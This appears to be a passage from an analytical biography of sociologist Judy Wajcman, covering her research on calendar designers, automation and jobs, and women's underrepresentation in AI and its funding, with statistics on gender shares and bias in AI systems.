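Wajcman studied the designers of digital calendars during a fellowship at Stanford University's Center for Advanced Study in the Behavioral Sciences in 2017–18. Many professionals use these calendars to organise their whole day. *The digital architecture of time management* (Wajcman, 2018) draws on interviews with eighteen men and two women who worked on calendar software as designers, engineers or product managers. All but one were between 25 and 40. She started with the team behind Timeful, an app Google had bought in 2015 that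 scheduled activities such as exercise and prompted people to do them. She then found others through personal contacts.

The interviewees designed for people like themselves. One manager reached his office by about six in the morning, had a different meeting every half hour from eight until six, then exercised, drove home and went straight to bed. He and his colleagues regarded time as a scarce resource that belongs to an individual, who should waste as little of it as possible. They believed that people are bad at avoiding waste and that software should coach them. Many expected the calendar to become an automated assistant, learning its owner's habits and making appointments without being asked.

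In *How Silicon Valley sets time*, Wajcman (2018) connects this view of time with the grid of the digital calendar. The calendar represents every activity as a block of a certain length, which the user can drag to another slot as if all hours were alike. This works badly for vaguer plans. One designer explained that a calendar can show "this afternoon" only by blocking out one o'clock to five. Families with a paper wall calendar can write around the boxes, draw a line across a holiday or add a sticker.

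The most common personal entry in the interviewees' calendars was the gym, and the interviewees rarely mentioned caring for anyone. Wajcman suggests this is because many engineers are young men without such responsibilities. But the only senior woman engineer she interviewed also wanted software to track her day, to show her how little time she spent with her children and prompt her to spend more. Her answer complicates Wajcman's case for bringing more women into design. Women who succeed in a company may share its idea of well-spent time, or may have to adopt it, as Wajcman herself had argued in *Managing Like a Man*.

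The calendars also served employers. Many companies let staff see each other's schedules and book any empty slot, so some employees invented meetings to keep time for themselves. They had to vary these meetings, because an identical one every day looked fake. One interviewee said that women used the trick to be with their children in the early morning, when ambitious colleagues liked to hold meetings.

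Twenty interviews with designers who know each other can reveal what designers assume, but a study of users would be needed to establish whether calendars change how anyone else thinks about time. Erickson and Wajcman (2022) pursued the subject in *Optimizing temporal capital*, but again interviewed designers, at four software companies.

### "Is it really different this time?"

The designers' hope that automation will give people more time has a gloomier counterpart in the fear that it will take their jobs. Wajcman (2017), in *Automation*, a review essay for the *British Journal of Sociology*, examined four books about the future:

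- Martin Ford's *The Rise of the Robots* predicted mass unemployment. Workers who lost their jobs to earlier machines had found others, but Ford thought computers would displace skilled professionals as well.
- Richard and Daniel Susskind's *The Future of the Professions* expected intelligent systems to take over much of the work of lawyers, doctors and teachers, and welcomed the prospect of cheap expert advice for everyone.
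- Erik Brynjolfsson and Andrew McAfee's *The Second Machine Age* also expected many jobs to disappear, but held that the right policies could create good new ones.
- John Urry's *What is the Future?* urged social scientists to take part in imagining and planning the future, because those who control ideas about it have power.

Wajcman agreed with Urry and thought *The Second Machine Age* was the best of the other three books. Her title refers to the claim that past experience no longer applies because computers differ from all earlier machines. She thought the evidence for this claim was weak. Ford relied heavily on striking feats, such as IBM's Watson winning the quiz show *Jeopardy!*. He also cited an estimate by Carl Frey and Michael Osborne that about half of American jobs were vulnerable to automation within two decades. Frey and Osborne had assessed whole occupations rather than the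 tasks in individual jobs. This can exaggerate the risk, because people in an occupation that looks easy to automate may spend much of the day on tasks a machine cannot do. Wajcman concluded that there was "little convincing evidence" of large-scale technological unemployment, either then or in the immediate future.

She also objected that the books on automation treated technology as a force from outside society. Even Brynjolfsson and McAfee, who wanted governments to deal with the effects, did not ask why companies developed these machines and not others. Wajcman thought the reason was profit. She argued that companies were using digital technology to create "not less work but more worse jobs", and pointed to the low-paid workers who cleaned data, rated web pages and filtered out pornography. Many found this work through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's online marketplace for small tasks, and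 were not on the payroll of the companies they served.

Wajcman argued that the Susskinds had overlooked the emotional work of nurses, most of whom are women, when they suggested that software could use a patient's psychological profile to deliver bad news with empathy. She also doubted that the care of old people needed robots, since the shortage of carers might disappear if the job paid as well as coding. She rejected the idea that machines would judge more fairly than tired or prejudiced experts, because algorithms can reproduce discrimination. Google, for example, had shown advertisements for highly paid jobs mainly to men.

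Ford, Brynjolfsson and McAfee proposed a guaranteed basic income for people who lost their jobs, but Wajcman was wary of the idea. She imagined people in Silicon Valley still working at all hours and paying everyone else to watch television, even though she saw plenty of work that needed doing. She thought the real problem was how unequally work, time and money were already distributed.

### Who decides, and what machines can do

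Much of the essay is about who decides which machines are built and how companies use them, and about who benefits. More capable machines do not refute these arguments, and may make the decisions more important. But Wajcman also made claims about what machines can do. She wrote that artificial neural networks do not learn as people do, that online systems could not convey all of a professional's expertise, and that human beings "will always have value to add" by working with machines.

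These claims look much weaker now, at least for software. AI systems write working programs from plain-language descriptions, which used to take a trained engineer. Ford's evidence was thin, but he was right that computers would do highly skilled work. Whether they learn as people do matters little here, because they can write code either way.

Writing software is very different from comforting a patient, and the fact that a machine can write software does not prove that people have nothing left to add. But Wajcman's "always" was a prediction about every future machine, and the limits of the machines she knew in 2017 could not justify it.

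Her conclusion about unemployment was more cautious, since it covered only the time of writing and the immediate future and did not rule out large job losses later.

A count of jobs cannot test her claim that technology was creating worse jobs, because it does not measure pay, hours or security. She supported the claim with examples, not figures. She accepted that machines might take over work such as cleaning data, but expected new kinds of job to appear as companies looked for other ways to make money. This makes her claim hard to refute, because the disappearance of any one kind of bad job would not count against it.

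## The Alan Turing Institute and research on AI, 2019 to 2026

Wajcman led the Women in Data Science and AI project, part of the Alan Turing Institute's public policy programme, from 2019 to 2025. The project was meant to support practical measures to bring more women into the field. In *Where are the women?* (2021), Wajcman and Erin Young, the project's postdoctoral researcher, divided the problem into three areas: how many women work in data science and AI and in what jobs, what their workplaces are like, and how bias enters the design of AI. The institute used the findings in its January 2022 response to a House of Commons inquiry into diversity in science and technology (Alan Turing Institute, *EDI Annual Report October 2021-2022*, 2023).

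LSE also lists Wajcman as a member of the standing committee of AI100, Stanford University's One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence. The committee commissions a separate panel to write a report on AI and its effects on society about every five years.

### Which jobs women do

Young, Wajcman and the data scientist Laila Sprejer published the project's main report, also called *Where are the women?*, in 2021. They analysed the careers of data and AI professionals in several countries, using LinkedIn data from the recruitment firm Quotacom. Because LinkedIn profiles list people's job histories, the researchers could see who changed jobs and who left the industry, which a count of staff would not show.

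*The Effects of AI on the Working Lives of Women* (Collett, Neff and Gouvea Gomes, 2022) summarises several of the results. Women were more likely than men to work in analytics and in preparing and exploring data, and less likely to work in engineering and machine learning, which have higher status and pay. Women in the technology sector changed jobs more often and were more likely to leave it. Yet women in data science and AI had more formal education than men in every industry. The report also found that men listed more skills on their profiles than women did.

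The result on education makes it hard to blame women's lower position on a general lack of qualifications. But that result concerns the level of education, not the subject, and a doctorate in psychology may count for less with a machine-learning team than a master's degree in computer science. The researchers connected the result on skills with self-confidence, but part of the difference may come from the jobs themselves, since engineers may have more named tools and programming languages to list than analysts do. The profiles also don't record why women left the industry.

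In *Mind the gender gap* (2023), the journal version, Young, Wajcman and Sprejer treated data science and AI as a rare chance to study a prestigious profession while it was still forming. Wajcman had argued that computing inherited its link with masculinity from older trades. Data science had no craft tradition or old union rules of its own, but men still predominated in its most prestigious jobs. This supports her view that the link can form again in new work, although data science recruited many people from computing and so was not entirely new.

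### How many women work in AI?

The project's headline figure is that women make up about 20 per cent of data science and AI professionals in the UK. The Alan Turing Institute's *Rebalancing Innovation* (2023) gives this figure, citing the 2021 report. An article called *Encouraging women in tech is essential to protect society against AI bias* describes the institute's 20 per cent more narrowly, as the share of women among UK data and AI researchers on Google Scholar, an index of academic publications. If the figure comes from Google Scholar, it describes people who publish research and may not hold for the whole workforce. It is still plausible for the workforce, because BCS's *Gender Diversity in the Tech Sector Report 2025* (2025) puts women at one in five of all British IT specialists, a share that has barely changed in a decade.

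The more widely quoted figure of 22 per cent is global and older. Nesta, a British innovation foundation, traces it to the World Economic Forum's *Global Gender Gap Report* of 2018, which counted AI professionals on LinkedIn. Some publications still use it as if it were current, including Vargas-Solar's *Bridging the Divide* (2025) and the Friedrich-Ebert-Stiftung's *The gender gap in AI*.

The World Economic Forum's later *Gender gaps in jobs of tomorrow* reports that women hold 32.4 per cent of "Data and AI" roles, 0.1 percentage points less than in February 2018. The share had hardly changed, so the difference between 22 and 32 per cent must come mainly from who is counted as working in AI. A definition that includes more data analysts will probably include more women, because the Turing researchers found women concentrated in analysis.

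Women made up 26 per cent of people newly hired into AI roles in the United States in 2025, compared with half of new hires in other occupations, according to LinkedIn figures published in August 2026 and reported in Axios' *Women are missing out on the AI jobs boom*.

| Who was counted | Women's share | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| Authors of peer-reviewed AI articles worldwide, 2020 | 14% | Collett and colleagues |
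| Authors at 21 leading AI conferences | 18% | Nesta |
| UK data science and AI professionals | about 20% | Alan Turing Institute |
| AI professionals on LinkedIn worldwide, 2018 | 22% | Nesta |
| New hires in US AI roles, 2025 | 26% | Axios |
| "Data and AI" roles, World Economic Forum | 32.4% | World Economic Forum |

The 26 per cent is women's share of new hires, who are only a small part of the workforce, so it should not be read as a rise from 20 or 22 per cent. Suppose a company employs 1,000 AI staff, of whom 200 are women, and hires another 200 people, 26 per cent of them women. If nobody leaves, women's share rises from 20 to 21 per cent. If a fifth of the original women and a tenth of the original men leave, it falls to 19.6 per cent. Women's higher rate of leaving, which the Turing researchers found in the technology sector, could therefore cancel out an improvement in recruitment.

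The LinkedIn data also suggest that the hierarchy of 2021 has lasted. Men took 82 per cent of new jobs as "member of technical staff", a title common in AI laboratories, with a median advertised salary of $223,000. Data annotators, who label the examples AI systems learn from, were about half women, and their median advertised salary was $51,000. HR Brew reports from the same research that women held 13 per cent of executive posts at AI companies in 27 countries.

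Part of the gap is common to technical work. The Persistent reports that women's share of AI jobs was nearly ten percentage points lower than their share of other jobs after LinkedIn adjusted for country and type of role. The American figures for new hires, which are not adjusted in this way, differ by 24 points. The two comparisons cover different countries and groups of workers, so subtracting one from the other would not give a meaningful figure, but the difference is a reason not to attribute all 24 points to AI employers.

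### Who gets the money

*Rebalancing Innovation*, which Wajcman wrote with Young and Julia De Miguel Velazquez, shifted the focus from employees to founders. Venture capital firms, which buy shares in young companies that may grow quickly, influence which AI products reach the market and what kind of companies make them. The subject therefore follows from Wajcman's argument since 1985 that money helps determine which technologies exist.

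The researchers used the commercial database PitchBook to count deals with UK start-ups from 2012 to 2022. Companies founded only by women made 2.1 per cent of the AI deals and raised 0.3 per cent of the money. The averages for mixed teams below are the capital divided by the number of deals.

| Founders | AI deals | Capital raised in AI | Average AI deal | Average deal, all sectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
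| Men only | 6,428 | £55.1 billion | £8.6 million | £11.0 million |
| Men and women | 1,478 | £14.2 billion | £9.6 million | £8.2 million |
| Women only | 173 | £0.2 billion | £1.3 million | £2.5 million |

The result for mixed teams complicates the report's account, which concentrates on the contrast between all-male and all-female teams. In AI, companies founded by men and women together raised slightly more per deal, on average, than companies founded by men alone. Differences in team size could mask prejudice against mixed teams, because they have at least two founders by definition, whereas some of the all-male companies may have had only one, and investors may prefer larger teams.

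The figures also cannot establish why all-female teams raised so little. They cover only completed deals and don't record how many companies asked for money, how much they wanted or how many investors refused. They also combine small early investments with large later ones. Suppose every early deal is worth £1 million and every later deal £20 million, whoever the founders are. A group with 40 per cent later deals will average £8.6 million, and a group with fewer than 2 per cent will average £1.3 million. Discrimination in early funding could still explain why so few women's companies reached the later stage. Wajcman and her colleagues used only descriptive statistics and named the stages of funding as a subject for further work.

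They also found that women made up at least half of the decision-makers at 4.5 per cent of the British venture capital firms that took part in AI deals, and that these firms supplied 3.4 per cent of the whole group's investment. The report cites other research in which firms with women partners were more likely to back women founders, but its own published figures do not show which companies each investor backed. It recommends that the government and industry bodies set targets for recruiting and promoting women, and that venture capital firms report how their investments affect equality.

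The report's appendix mistakenly defines the deals as financings of companies based in the United States, which contradicts the rest of the text. The wording probably comes from PitchBook's definitions for its American research.

### Does it matter who designs AI?

Wajcman regards the shortage of women as a cause of bias in AI as well as an injustice to women who want the jobs. She told Mangelsdorf that it "directly feeds into" the way AI reproduces inequality, and that for forty years her solution had been a more diverse group of designers. None of the project's three main publications tested this link, because they measured women's jobs and funding rather than comparing the systems that different teams built.

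She accepts that data matter. In the same conversation she explained that crime data come mostly from poor black areas, so a justice system that relies on them will concentrate on those areas again. On the rival view, such data are the main problem, and engineers of any background can deal with it. They can collect examples of people whom the old data left out, compare a system's errors for different groups, and adjust it until the errors are similar.

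Wajcman's own research on Wikipedia offers some support to both sides. In *"Anyone can edit", not everyone does* (2017), she and the media scholar Heather Ford noted that women made up fewer than one in ten of the encyclopedia's editors, although nobody had barred them, and argued that the site's rules and software added to the inequality. For example, articles must rest on published sources, so editors of either sex find it hard to write about a woman scientist whom newspapers and reference books ignored. If there were more women editors, they might notice the omission and look harder for sources, or campaign to change the rule. But past neglect would still limit what they could do, much as old data limit the designer of an algorithm.

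She also gave Mangelsdorf an example that fits the technical view rather well. A Google search for "inventor" used to return mostly white men, and the company was changing its results so that a search for "physicist" would also show women and black physicists. She thought search might be easier to fix than social media, where companies profit from outrageous content. Changing the algorithm can therefore remove some kinds of bias, but somebody has to decide that the old results were a problem.

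Face recognition shows how that can happen. Joy Buolamwini, a black computer scientist, became interested in the subject when software failed to detect her face until she put on a white mask. In *Gender Shades* (2018), she and Timnit Gebru tested three commercial programs that classified faces as male or female. The error rate reached 34.7 per cent for darker-skinned women but never exceeded 0.8 per cent for lighter-skinned men. When Buolamwini and Deborah Raji repeated the test for *Actionable Auditing* (2019), all three companies had released new versions that made far fewer errors on darker-skinned women. Buolamwini's experience helped to reveal the fault, and the companies then reduced it by technical means, too quickly for their workforces to have changed much.

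*Biased Programmers? Or Biased Data?* (2020), by Bo Cowgill and colleagues, reports the most direct experiment. About 400 AI engineers each wrote a program to predict people's performance in mathematics. The researchers randomly varied what the engineers received, including the quality of the training data, financial incentives, reminders about bias and technical advice. They examined 8.2 million predictions about 20,000 people. Biased data caused most of the bias. The researchers found no evidence that women, members of minorities, or engineers who scored low on a test of unconscious gender bias wrote less biased programs.

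This is strong evidence against the idea that women will write fairer code when given the same task and data. But the experiment supported diversity in another way. Engineers from the same demographic group tended to make similar errors, so combining predictions from different groups improved accuracy. If two predictions have errors with the same variance σ² and a correlation of ρ, the error of their average has a variance of σ²(1 + ρ)/2. For illustrative correlations of 0.8 and 0.4, averaging reduces the variance by 10 and 30 per cent respectively. However, greater overall accuracy does not guarantee equal treatment of each group.

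Cowgill and colleagues also decided in advance what the engineers would predict and what data they would have. In a company, designers or their managers make those choices, and Wajcman's argument is stronger there. In *Who do we invent for?* (2021), Rembrand Koning, Sampsa Samila and John-Paul Ferguson studied American biomedical patents filed from 1976 to 2010. Patents from all-female teams were 35 per cent more likely than those from all-male teams to concern women's health. Nesta found that women in AI research contributed more than men to publications on social and ethical questions. Neither study assigned people to projects at random, so employers or funders may have steered women towards these subjects. Both are evidence of a link between who does the work and which problems receive attention, but neither shows that an algorithm for hiring or policing would discriminate less if women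 had built it.

Wajcman has also moved away from a simple argument about how many women work in technology. In *Feminism confronts AI*, Wajcman and Young (2023) argue that greater diversity requires an upheaval in the culture and politics of technology companies, as well as more women and people from marginalised groups. This accounts for cases such as the home economists whom microwave engineers ignored. It also makes the claim harder to test, because if a diverse team builds a biased system, a defender can always say that the company's culture had not changed enough.

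While the Turing was hosting Wajcman's research project on women in AI, it appointed four men to senior scientific roles, and more than 180 people signed a letter asking its leaders to consider the gender disparity and whether "all voices are being heard", as Personnel Today's *Alan Turing Institute employees question commitment to diversity* reported.

### Awards and the 2026 interview

The Society for Social Studies of Science gave its 2021 Bernal Prize, for distinguished contributions to science and technology studies (STS), to Wajcman and Nelly Oudshoorn. Wajcman had used Oudshoorn's history of the contraceptive pill in *TechnoFeminism*. Wajcman's *Pressed for Time* had already won the Ludwik Fleck prize. In her acceptance statement for the Bernal Prize, Wajcman said she could not imagine her work without either STS or second-wave feminism, the women's movement that began in the 1960s.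 LSE lists a fellowship for her at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton for 2025–26 but does not give its subject.

In August 2026 Wajcman gave the Polish Press Agency an interview, published by its science news service, Nauka w Polsce. She said that seven companies (Apple, Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta, Nvidia and Tesla) completely dominated the technology market, and that users should have much more influence over what such companies develop. She also said that the creators of many technologies hide that they are mainly for military use. Her example was the drone, which companies promoted as a way to deliver parcels and medicines. She acknowledged that drones save lives, but said that armed forces also use them to watch and kill people. The example shows that a technology can have both civilian and military uses, but not that its creators hide a mainly military purpose.

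Some of Wajcman's comments continued her earlier work. She thought AI would not necessarily save time, and compared it with email, which made each message quicker but led people to spend far longer on correspondence than they had on letters. She had not expected engineering to still have so few women, or newer fields such as AI and data science to repeat the pattern. Campaigns to attract women had had little effect in Britain and Australia. She attributed this partly to traditional ideas about gender roles in Western societies, since far more women study these subjects and work as engineers in Malaysia and China. The comparison is a good argument against the belief that women everywhere avoid engineering. Malaysia and China would also be useful places to study whether technology is better for women when more of its designers are women.
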